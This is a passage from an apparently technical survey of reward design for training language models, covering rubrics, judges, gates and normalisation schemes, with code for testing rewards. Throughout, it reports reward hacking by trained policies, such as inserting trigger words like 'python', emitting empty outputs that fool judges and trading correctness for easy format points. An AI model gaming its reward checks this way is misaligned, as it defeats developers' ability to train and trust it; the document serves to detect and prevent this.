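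A judge scores each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are averaged. If code can check the item exactly, as with "contains the letter R at least three times", the model also writes a program, and the item's final score is the average of the program's result and the judge's score. The researchers used the weighted totals to label the better response in each pair, then trained on the pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), which needs no reward function during training.

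| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.1% | 33.5% |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5% | 82.0% | 44.8% |
| Checklist | 75.3% | 84.1% | 36.2% |

FollowBench and InFoBench test detailed instructions, while AlpacaEval tests general requests. The title overstates the result, since the Skywork reward model did far better than the checklist on AlpacaEval. But the checklist was the only method that improved scores on every benchmark.

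On FollowBench, the mixture of code and judge (75.3%) beat code alone (73.6%) and the judge alone (73.8%). Adding code to the judge lowered success on format constraints, where code would be expected to help, from 68.7% to 64.0%, but raised success on content constraints from 55.2% to 66.4%. When training started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, leaving out the code gave better results. Averaging the two scores may be part of the problem, because a response that fails an exact check still gets half the points if the judge wrongly passes it.

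Early versions also taught the policy to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers gave every checklist an extra item requiring a direct answer without off-topic material.

### Rubric weights

A rubric is a similar list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. A model labels each criterion, and the labels have hand-set weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall".

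The weights did not help in the ablation. On 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the policy scored 37.2% with the weight labels and 38.8% without them. Better criteria mattered more, as the policy scored 35.9% with rubrics written by a model that was given a reference answer and 32.0% with rubrics written without one.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a different source of weights. A model compares the importance of each pair of criteria, in both orders, and the program computes the weights that best fit these comparisons. Suppose a question asks for the capital of France, and the criteria are the right city, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a closing scores 2/3, and a bare right answer scores 1/3. If the right city counts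 three times as much as each of the others, the wrong answer scores 0.4 and the right answer scores 0.6.

These weights picked the preferred response more often than equal weights on six preference benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers chose two settings separately for each of these benchmarks, which probably inflated the gains. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward using these weights raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score to 37.7%, compared with 33.8% for equal weights. Unlike OpenAI's method, this one needs no ranked responses, but that also means it has none to check the weights against.

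### A better judge with the same rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the judge's mistakes from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, wrongly credited 19.8% of the science criteria and wrongly denied 4.4%. The stronger judge wrongly credited 5.5% and wrongly denied 2.4%. During medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The most common mistake was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, which is a good reason to test one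 thing per criterion.

The rubric's flaws remained even with a stronger judge. The three reference models preferred the trained medical policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included too little about what to avoid. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to correctness and avoiding faults. This is the missing-proposition problem on a larger scale. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the preferences come from models rather than people.

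Negative criteria may not be enough if nobody knows how the policy will fail. In the ablation by Gunjal and colleagues, removing the pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, in which a model extracts new criteria during training by comparing the policy's current responses with a control model's. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) instead derives criteria from pairs of responses that people have already ranked.

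### Choosing code, a judge or both

*VerIF* compares code, a judge and a combination of the two on instructions with several constraints. Code was more accurate for length, format and keywords, and a judge for style and content. Dividing the constraints between them worked best overall. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes the same division.

When both score the same property, the order should depend on which of the code's verdicts is reliable.

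| Component | Scorer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Word limit, required keyword, valid JSON | code | the rule states the whole requirement |
| Match with a reference answer | code, then a judge on rejected answers | a match is reliable, a mismatch less so |
| Quality of a program or tool call | code, then a judge on those that pass | a fatal error is certain, a pass proves little |
| Tone, relevance, judgmental language | judge | no exact rule exists |

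For the third row, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends a gate that sets the judge's score to zero whenever the code check fails. Without this gate, partial credit from the judge can reinforce a response with a fatal error. It also recommends repeating the code's rules in the judge's prompt and logging each kind of violation separately.

A judge should usually answer several narrow questions instead of giving one overall grade. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports that scoring checklist items separately helped when the judge's verdicts were noisier. Each question also needs its own test on labelled responses. Even OpenAI's largest judge averaged 93.6% accuracy across all the propositions but only 82.9% on whether a response fully complied with the request.

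## How the cases combine their components

In six of the seven cases, the last step in computing the reward is to add up the scores. The seventh, the mathematics checker, accepts an answer if either the rules or the judge accepts it. The other six differ in what they do to the scores before adding them.

| Case | Components and ranges | Rule of combination | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | rules: 0 or 1; judge on rejected answers: 0 or 1 | either one suffices | the rules reject correct answers, the judge accepts gibberish |
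| Reasoning with a length limit | correctness: 0 or 1; length: 0 or 1 | sum | responses get shorter and fewer are right |
| Tool calls (ToolRL) | format: 0 to 1; correctness: −3 to 3 | sum | a call to the wrong tool earns credit for its arguments |
| Programs | tests passed: 0 to 1; length: 0 or 1; clean run: 0 or 1 | gate on length, then sum | fewer crashes, but hardly more correct programs |
| Prose with constraints | each constraint: 0 or 1 | sum | keywords replace the answer |
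| Search agent | F1: 0 to 1; grounding bonus; three penalties | sum, later a gate | grounded but wrong answers |
| Safe refusals (OpenAI) | 20 probabilities from a judge: 0 to 1; helpfulness: no fixed range | sum with fitted weights | no proposition covers the fault |

### What a weight means in a sum

A weighted sum lets a high score on one component make up for a low score on another. This suits a developer who would accept a slightly longer response for a slightly clearer one. It causes problems when one component measures the main purpose of the training and the others measure qualities that are merely nice to have.

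A component's influence depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* that when GRPO normalises a total, each component counts in proportion to its standard deviation. In ToolRL, both components have a weight of 1. If half the rollouts in a group get the top score on each component and half get the bottom score, the standard deviations are 3 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so correctness counts six times as much. In a group where every call is equally good, correctness has a standard deviation of 0, so format alone determines the normalised total.

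### The general case for a gate

Liu and colleagues write a gate as a threshold: component k keeps its score if component l is at least t, and otherwise becomes 0. With a correctness score c of 0 or 1 and an extra e between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = c + w · c · e

With the gate, a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets between 1 and 1 + w. A wrong answer can't outscore a right one at any positive weight, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much easier the extra is to earn. A plain sum with a weight below 1 also keeps right answers ahead, but only the gate stops the extra from producing full-sized advantages when every answer in a group is wrong.

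When a component counts only if the answer is correct, it provides no training signal on prompts the policy always fails. This gate also makes false negatives more harmful, because when the checker rejects a correct answer, the rollout loses the extra reward as well as the point for correctness. A developer should therefore fix a checker that rejects correct answers before making other components depend on it.

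Some designs put the gate on a property that is easy to check instead of on the goal, as Magistral does with format. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images and scored each caption for precision, coverage of a reference caption and language. The language score counts only if the caption's length, divided by the reference's, falls between two limits. Both limits are needed because a policy can gain coverage by rambling and precision by saying very little. They preferred this to a penalty proportional to the difference in length, which could pull captions towards the reference length before the policy had explored alternatives. Bai and colleagues put a gate inside a rubric, so a response that fails any essential criterion gets 0 for the whole rubric.

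### Normalising each component first

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), the method of Liu and colleagues, changes the order of operations. For each prompt, it

1. subtracts the group's mean from each component and divides by that component's standard deviation;
2. multiplies the results by the weights and adds them;
3. normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding components doesn't make the updates larger.

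Runs without the third step occasionally failed to converge.

The next table uses the earlier example of groups of two rollouts, each scored on two components worth 0 or 1. The standard deviations use a denominator of one less than the number of rollouts, and the GDPO column omits the third step.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
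| 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |

GDPO gives a rollout that wins on both components twice the advantage of one that wins on a single component. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation does the same here, but Liu and colleagues find that GDPO keeps far more distinct sets of advantages when there are more rollouts or components.

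The paper's other example is less convincing. Three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on the first component and 0, 0, 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives none of them an advantage, while the paper says that GDPO would. Each component's normalised scores are nonzero, but the second component's are exactly the negatives of the first's, so they cancel at equal weights. Separate normalisation can't resolve a conflict between two components that the designer has weighted equally.

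### Tool calls with and without the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on ToolRL's data and reward, training for 100 steps with four rollouts per prompt. The table gives averages over five runs. Accuracy is the mean of three parts of the Berkeley leaderboard, so it is not comparable with the ToolRL scores given earlier.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
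| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Dropping the standard deviation, a simpler attempt to keep the distinctions, produced a policy that earned about as much correctness reward as under GDPO but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the components' ranges may be another reason. Correctness spans 6 points and format spans 1, so without the division, a group that differs only on format produces a small update. Ordinary GRPO scales that update up to full size.

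The ranges also complicate the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. Normalising each component separately puts format on the same scale as correctness, whereas in the summed reward its range was a sixth as wide as that of correctness. GDPO therefore changed the balance of the reward as well as the resolution of the advantages. The tool-calling comparison doesn't include a GRPO run with a heavier weight on format, which would have helped to separate the two effects. However, accuracy also rose, by 2.6 and 1.7 points, and a heavier format weight wouldn't obviously explain that.

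### The four rollouts again

In the pen example, A was right but long, B was wrong but short, C was wrong and long, and D was right and short. All four had the correct format, so the format component doesn't affect the advantages. The following code computes the advantages under the plain sum, under separate normalisation, and with a gate on length.

```python
from statistics import mean, pstdev

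def normalise(values, floor=1e-6):
    spread = pstdev(values)
    if spread < floor:
        return [0.0] * len(values)
    return [(v - mean(values)) / spread for v in values]

def weighted(columns, weights):
    return [sum(w * s for w, s in zip(weights, row))
            for row in zip(*columns)]

def summed(columns, weights):             # add, then normalise
    return normalise(weighted(columns, weights))

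def separate(columns, weights, floor=0.05):   # normalise, then add
    return weighted([normalise(c, floor) for c in columns], weights)

correct = [1, 0, 0, 1]                    # rollouts A, B, C, D
short = [0, 1, 0, 1]
gated = [c * s for c, s in zip(correct, short)]

print(summed([correct, short], [1, 1]))
print(separate([correct, short], [1, 1]))
print(summed([correct, gated], [1, 1]))
```

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
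|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, equal weights | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Plain sum, correctness weighted 2 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | +1.34 |
| Gate on length, then sum | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 | +1.51 |
| Gate on length, then separate normalisation | +0.42 | −1.58 | −1.58 | +2.73 |

The two rows with separate normalisation show values from before the batch step, so only their proportions matter. Separate normalisation leaves A and B tied, because each scores higher on one component and lower on the other by the same amount. It also widens the gap between C and D, whose order was already clear.

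A heavier weight and a gate both break the tie, but the weight still rewards B for being short, while the gate treats the two wrong answers, B and C, alike. When the gate is combined with separate normalisation, A's advantage is a smaller share of D's (0.15 instead of 0.20). This is because only D now earns the length point, and dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare point worth more.

### When separate normalisation makes things worse

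That extra value for rare scores can rank a right answer below a wrong one. Suppose eight of sixteen rollouts are right, and one of the right ones lacks the required tags. Its correctness advantage is +1, but its format advantage is −3.87 because it is the only rollout that fails on format, so its total is −2.87. Each wrong answer has the tags and gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. With the same equal weights, the plain sum would have given them the same score.

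Continuous scores are more vulnerable. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the component's standard deviation on that prompt, so a component that barely varies gets a very large weight. Suppose a style judge scores four rollouts as follows.

| Rollout | Correct | Style | Correctness advantage | Style advantage | Sum |
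|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | −1 | +1.41 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.79 | +1 | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The update encourages a wrong answer and discourages a right one because of a 0.02 difference in style score, which may be noise in the judge. The `floor` in the code prevents this by ignoring any component whose standard deviation is below 0.05.

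A related problem arises when the total reward barely varies between rollouts. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts by how much the reward varied. Prompts with almost no variation still produced substantial updates from the task reward, but those updates carried almost no useful information. They therefore leave such prompts out of the update.

Separate normalisation can still work with continuous scores. Ye and colleagues applied it to their three caption scores, which are all based on a model's judgments, and report better performance than with ordinary GRPO.

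For the search agent, though, none of Verma's four versions of separate normalisation beat the gated sum. The first used the five components directly and failed. The second replaced them with components for search strategy and crashed. The third added a gate and ran out of memory around step 213. The fourth budgeted the reward by marginal utility, and the agent had learned nothing by about step 250.

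Verma calls this a clean negative result and argues that because F1, grounding and cost are correlated, their separate advantages contradict one another. That explanation is only partly right. Searching more can raise both grounding and the cost penalty, and those two do conflict. But if F1 and grounding rise together, their advantages have the same sign and add up. Verma's other explanation, that the F1 signal was diluted, is more plausible, since F1 went from dominating the reward to being one of several components on an equal scale. The crash and the memory failure are little evidence for or against the method.

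### Correlated components

A sum counts whatever two components share twice. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, leave the summed reward alone and change what GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum depends on the covariance of every pair of components, and a component with a large range dominates those covariances. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead, which have no scale:

Ai = (Ri − mean(R1, ..., RG)) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of components)

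The sum includes each component's correlation with itself, which is 1, and counts the correlation between each pair of components twice. Components that don't vary in the group count as 0. The denominator is √2 for two uncorrelated components and 2 for two identical ones.

CorrGRPO uses the same denominator for every rollout in a group, so it never changes their order. A and B still tie at 0, and C and D get −0.71 and +0.71. In the two-rollout example, totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages (±0.5) as totals of 0 and 2, so CorrGRPO doesn't restore the distinction that GDPO was designed to keep.

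CorrGRPO changes how much one group counts compared with another. When only one of sixteen wrong answers earns a format point, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.87 whatever the format weight. Under CorrGRPO, the denominator is 1, so a weight of 0.05 gives an advantage of 0.05 · 15/16 ≈ 0.047. A component with a small weight therefore has a small effect even when nothing else varies, and this may help more than the way CorrGRPO treats correlation.

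Hu and colleagues trained programming models with seven reward components, including syntax, passing every test, similarity to a reference program and speed. The figures are average success rates on four benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
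| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO came first at every model size, while GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at 7B. CorrGRPO also got more tool calls exactly right than GRPO with all three models, but on the 80-example test split of the training data, two of its three leads amount to about one example each. Its leads on API-Bank, a separate benchmark, were 1.1 to 3.9 points. The paper's main tables can't show that the correlations are responsible, because they leave out GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would also keep small weights small.

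A more drastic approach removes the correlation from the scores themselves with a linear transformation called whitening. Olaleye and colleagues tried this on tool calls with three and four components. Training reward was 3.8% and 3.9% higher, respectively, than with GDPO, and it was higher in all ten paired runs. But accuracy on held-out questions was slightly lower with three components and 0.03 lower with four.

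Whitening can give a component a negative weight, so that a higher score on it lowers the reward. With two components weighted a > b, this happens to the one with the smaller weight when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run, correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, and their effective weights became 2.94 and −2.01. The policy learned to avoid the format, and its format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. This reversal cannot happen with two equally weighted components. Bai and colleagues also use whitening, with equal weights, and report better instruction following and writing from the LongCat-Flash model.

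### Weights that change during training

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length reward rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and the most common result was a wrong answer that earned both the format and length rewards.

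The researchers call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because each component measured something useful and the problem came from adding them up. This explanation fits the scoring, since a wrong answer with both easy points scores 2, more than the 1 given to a right answer with neither. The untrained model followed the format only 26% of the time on the test problems, so right answers without the easy points must have been common at the start.

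Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recomputes the weights during training. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of each component, and the latest change Δ in the mean. From these it computes

- shortfall: S = softplus(5 · (average of all the means − μ))
- volatility: V = 1 + σ/μ
- lack of progress: P = softplus(−5 · Δ)

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x), a smooth function that stays positive. Each component's weight is proportional to S · V · P, and the weights average 1. A component gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot for its mean or has stopped improving.

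Suppose the mean scores are close to those at step 40, with accuracy at 0.09 and format and length at 0.94 each, and that all three are scores of 0 or 1 that have stopped changing. S is then 2.89 and V is 4.18 for accuracy, while S is 0.22 and V is 1.25 for both format and length. The resulting weights are 2.87 for accuracy and 0.06 each for format and length. The wrong answer that earns both the format and length points now scores 0.13, and the right answer that earns neither scores 2.87.

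The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with format compliance in brackets.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% (25.6%) | 8.5% (19.9%) |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5% (94.4%) | 15.9% (97.8%) |
| More weight on low-scoring components | 43.5% (97.0%) | 16.0% (93.2%) |
| More weight on improving components | 51.2% (95.6%) | 16.4% (65.3%) |
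| AMRP | 60.7% (70.2%) | 18.6% (97.2%) |

On Qwen3-4B, AMRP scores 23.2 points higher than fixed weights, mostly because training with fixed weights made the model worse. AMRP's gain over the untrained model is 4.8 points, nearly all of it on the two harder benchmarks. With other settings of its constants, AMRP averaged between 54.5% and 60.7%, and the lowest of these averages is below the untrained model's. Fixed weights did not cause similar harm on the weaker DeepSeek model.

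On Qwen3-4B, fixed weights with GDPO reached 52.5%, which was 15 points higher than with GRPO but still below the model's score without any training. AMRP raised the GDPO result to 57.2%, but it reached 60.7% with ordinary GRPO.

The comparison also omits two obvious alternatives. Yuan and colleagues report no results for a gate, or for a fixed weighting under which every right answer outscores every wrong one. They tried fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which gave 45.9%, but at those weights a wrong answer with both easy points ties with a right answer that has neither.

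Adaptive weights make more sense where neither component can serve as the gate. Yuan and colleagues rewarded correctness and citation quality on questions that require cited sources. With fixed weights, Qwen3-4B rose from 37.1% to 38.4% on correctness and from 48.4% to 63.7% on citations. With the adaptive weights of AMRP, it reached 43.7% and 74.6%.

Because AMRP's formulas treat a low average as neglect, they can put the most weight on the least reliable measure. A component may score low because its checker rejects good responses or because the task is impossible. The method also needs comparable scales, since a component that rarely scores above 0.5 will always seem to lag.

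### Constraints and saturating transforms

Some components have a level that is good enough. If 95% of responses are within the length limit, a developer may not care about the rest. A constraint expresses this directly: maximise the goal, provided that the average of component i stays at or above a target ci. The usual method multiplies the component by a weight λ and adjusts it after each step:

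λ ← max(0, λ + η · (ci − average score))

Here η sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.9, η of 0.5 and λ at 0.2, an average of 0.7 raises λ to 0.3, and an average of 0.98 lowers it to 0.16. If the policy keeps meeting the target, λ reaches 0 and the component stops affecting training. Under GRPO, normalisation can scale a small weight back up, but not a weight of exactly 0.

Hu and colleagues cite the example of Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to limits on harm. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) uses constraints to keep a policy from pushing a learned reward past the point where it stops being a useful guide. But a policy can exploit a constraint on an average, for example by shortening easy answers to meet a length target while leaving hard ones as long as before.

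A saturating transform instead flattens each component's score at the top. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a learned score r with

u = log(1 / (1 + e^−(r − r0)))

where r0 is the score of a reference response. Raising r from 2 below the reference to the reference itself adds 1.43 to u. Raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11. Suppose one response matches the reference on both helpfulness and safety, and another is 4 points better on helpfulness and 4 points worse on safety. Their raw sums are equal, but the transformed sums are −1.39 and −4.04. If each 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r0)) is the probability that the response is good in that respect, and the two are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that it is good in both.

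For a component worth 0 or 1, this only changes the weight and adds a constant, because any transform maps the two values to two others. It is useful for scores without an upper limit, such as those from reward models. Bai and colleagues compress scores for a related reason. They take logarithms of the gaps between neighbouring rollouts so that one extreme score doesn't account for most of the group's advantage.

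### Choosing a rule

A plain sum is enough when the worst correct answer still scores higher than the best wrong one and the additional components are harmless on their own, as in Magistral's reward. It also suits components that a developer would be willing to trade off against each other. The weights need checking against the components' standard deviations in actual rollouts.

If one component is the goal and the others are easier, a gate on the goal is the better default. The gate works only if the policy succeeds on a fair share of prompts and the checker rejects few good responses. If the policy almost always fails, training should start with partial credit or easier prompts.

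Separate normalisation suits components that have very different ranges and should all affect the reward, provided that each varies by a meaningful amount within a group. It works well with a gate, which can set priorities among components where normalisation can't. Liu and colleagues got their best accuracy on long mathematics problems using both. For scores from a judge, normalisation needs a floor on the standard deviation.

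Adaptive weights are worth trying when several components matter equally, none can act as a gate, and the developer trusts all the checkers. A requirement with a clear target, such as keeping a set share of responses under a length limit, is best handled with a constraint, and unbounded scores from reward models are best passed through a saturating transform. When two components are nearly identical, deleting one is safer than whitening both.

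## Testing a reward function before and during training

A developer could have found several of the faults described so far before training, such as the conflicting format patterns in the GSM8K reward. Other faults appeared only after the policy had changed, so testing has to continue during the run. A reasonable order is:

1. Score awkward responses, such as an empty one or a copy of the prompt.
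2. Score trivial strategies over the whole dataset.
3. Compare the reward's verdicts with human labels on the policy's own responses.
4. Look for false positives that the policy could produce at will.
5. Start training, and log every component next to a held-out measure.
6. Read samples and repeat step 3 as the policy changes.
7. Pause the run when it meets a condition chosen in advance.
8. Compare the result with runs on a random reward and a format-only reward.

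### Awkward responses and trivial strategies

The following test uses the three-part reward from the pen example. It reports any bad response that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring good one.

```python
PROMPT = ("What do 14 pens cost at 3 dollars each? "
          "End with a line in this form:\nAnswer: <number>")
BAD = {"empty": "",
       "cut off": "14 pens at 3 dollars each cost 14 x 3 =",
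       "copied prompt": PROMPT,
       "constant": "Answer: 0"}
GOOD = {"plain": "14 x 3 = 42\nAnswer: 42",
        "long": "Count by threes. " * 30 + "\nAnswer: 42",
        "bold": "14 x 3 = 42\n**Answer: 42**"}

def check(reward, reference="42"):
    def score(text):
        return reward([text], [reference])[0]
    floor = min(score(text) for text in GOOD.values())
    for name, text in BAD.items():
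        if score(text) >= floor:
            print(f"{name}: {score(text)}, worst good response: {floor}")
```

Calling `check(composite)` reports all four bad responses.

| Response | Correct | Format | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Long right answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Right answer with the last line in bold | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
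| Cut off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Answer: 0" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A copy of the prompt earns as much as a long right answer because the prompt ends with a sample answer line. Counting length only when the answer is correct would put the long right answer ahead of every bad response. The bold answer needs a separate fix in the code that extracts the answer.

Empty responses are worth testing even when a model does the scoring. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed on mathematics problems. The policy settled on its exploit within about 170 steps, and 88% of the false positives were empty outputs. In another study they cite, Llama-3-70B marked single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" as correct answers 80.6% of the time, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. When researchers trained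 a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

Tests for equivalent answers can come from rewriting the references, as in Xin's audit of mathematical checkers.

Trivial strategies should be scored over the whole dataset, because a constant answer can get a high average score, as the program that always prints "no" did. If the best constant answer scores 0.70 and the untrained policy scores 0.65, the policy can gain 0.05 by switching to that answer, without learning anything about the task. The next function scores three trivial strategies.

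```python
from collections import Counter
from statistics import mean

def trivial_scores(reward, prompts, references):
    common = Counter(references).most_common(1)[0][0]
    strategies = {"empty": [""] * len(prompts),
                  "copy": prompts,
                  "constant": [f"Answer: {common}"] * len(prompts)}
    return {name: mean(reward(texts, references))
            for name, texts in strategies.items()}
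```

### Measuring errors against human labels

Next, people label a sample of responses as right or wrong, and the developer compares those labels with the reward function's outputs. The responses should come from the policy that is about to be trained, because error rates depend on which model wrote them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, so an average over easy problems would have hidden these errors.

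Two error rates summarise the comparison. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the reward accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses that it rejects. Youden's J, the index that Zarov and colleagues use for tests with yes-or-no answers, combines them:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts everything has a false-positive rate of 1 and a false-negative rate of 0, so its J is 0. A negative J means that wrong responses earn the reward more often than right ones.

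Gupta and Joshi quote error rates for two scorers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, which gives J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its J is 0.502.

If errors are random, J determines how strongly training separates right answers from wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, the average advantage of a right answer minus that of a wrong one is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The last two columns below apply this formula to the two scorers.

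| Scorer | J | Difference if half the answers are right | Difference if a tenth are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Rule-based checker | 0.896 | 1.80 | 3.14 |
| Model judge | 0.502 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The judge does worst on hard problems. If 10 of 100 responses are right, it accepts about 8 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. This helps explain why false positives can harm training more than false negatives at the same J. In programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, the policy scored 20.8 without errors. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

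A small test sample can easily miss false positives. If a checker accepts none of 100 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, with 16 rollouts per prompt, the checker would accept at least one wrong answer on many of the prompts the policy usually fails.

### Random errors slow learning

A policy can learn even when many of its rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the reward for a random 40% of the problems, so that every wrong answer to them earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. When they reversed the reward for 50% of the problems, the policy failed to learn.

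The formula for J fits both results. Reversing 40% of rewards gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, so right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones, and reversing 50% gives J = 0.

However, 72.0% and 75.9% are each run's highest scores, and the result depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. The pattern of noise also matters. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing rewards for individual responses, rather than for whole questions, would have little effect on the final result, but a later experiment in the survey found that reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Reversing up to 15% by group lowered them by less than 2.

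Wrong reference answers can do more damage than random reversals because a model tends to make the same mistakes repeatedly. Earlier work had reported that training on labels that were all wrong lowered performance by only about 5%. Bridgewater (2026), in a blog post about a study of noisy data, explains that many of those labels were actually right. When the labels were properly checked to be wrong, performance fell by over 9%. A developer should therefore check the reference answers even if training tolerates random noise.

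### Errors that the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on what the policy writes. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They started with an exact checker and added one fault at a time, such as accepting any response that contained the word "python". The table shows accuracy after up to 500 training steps.

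| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The untrained Qwen model scored 20.6%, so training with the "python" fault left it worse than before. The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, which was usually wrong, instead of just adding the word to normal answers. "Certainly" did less harm because the policy put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic.

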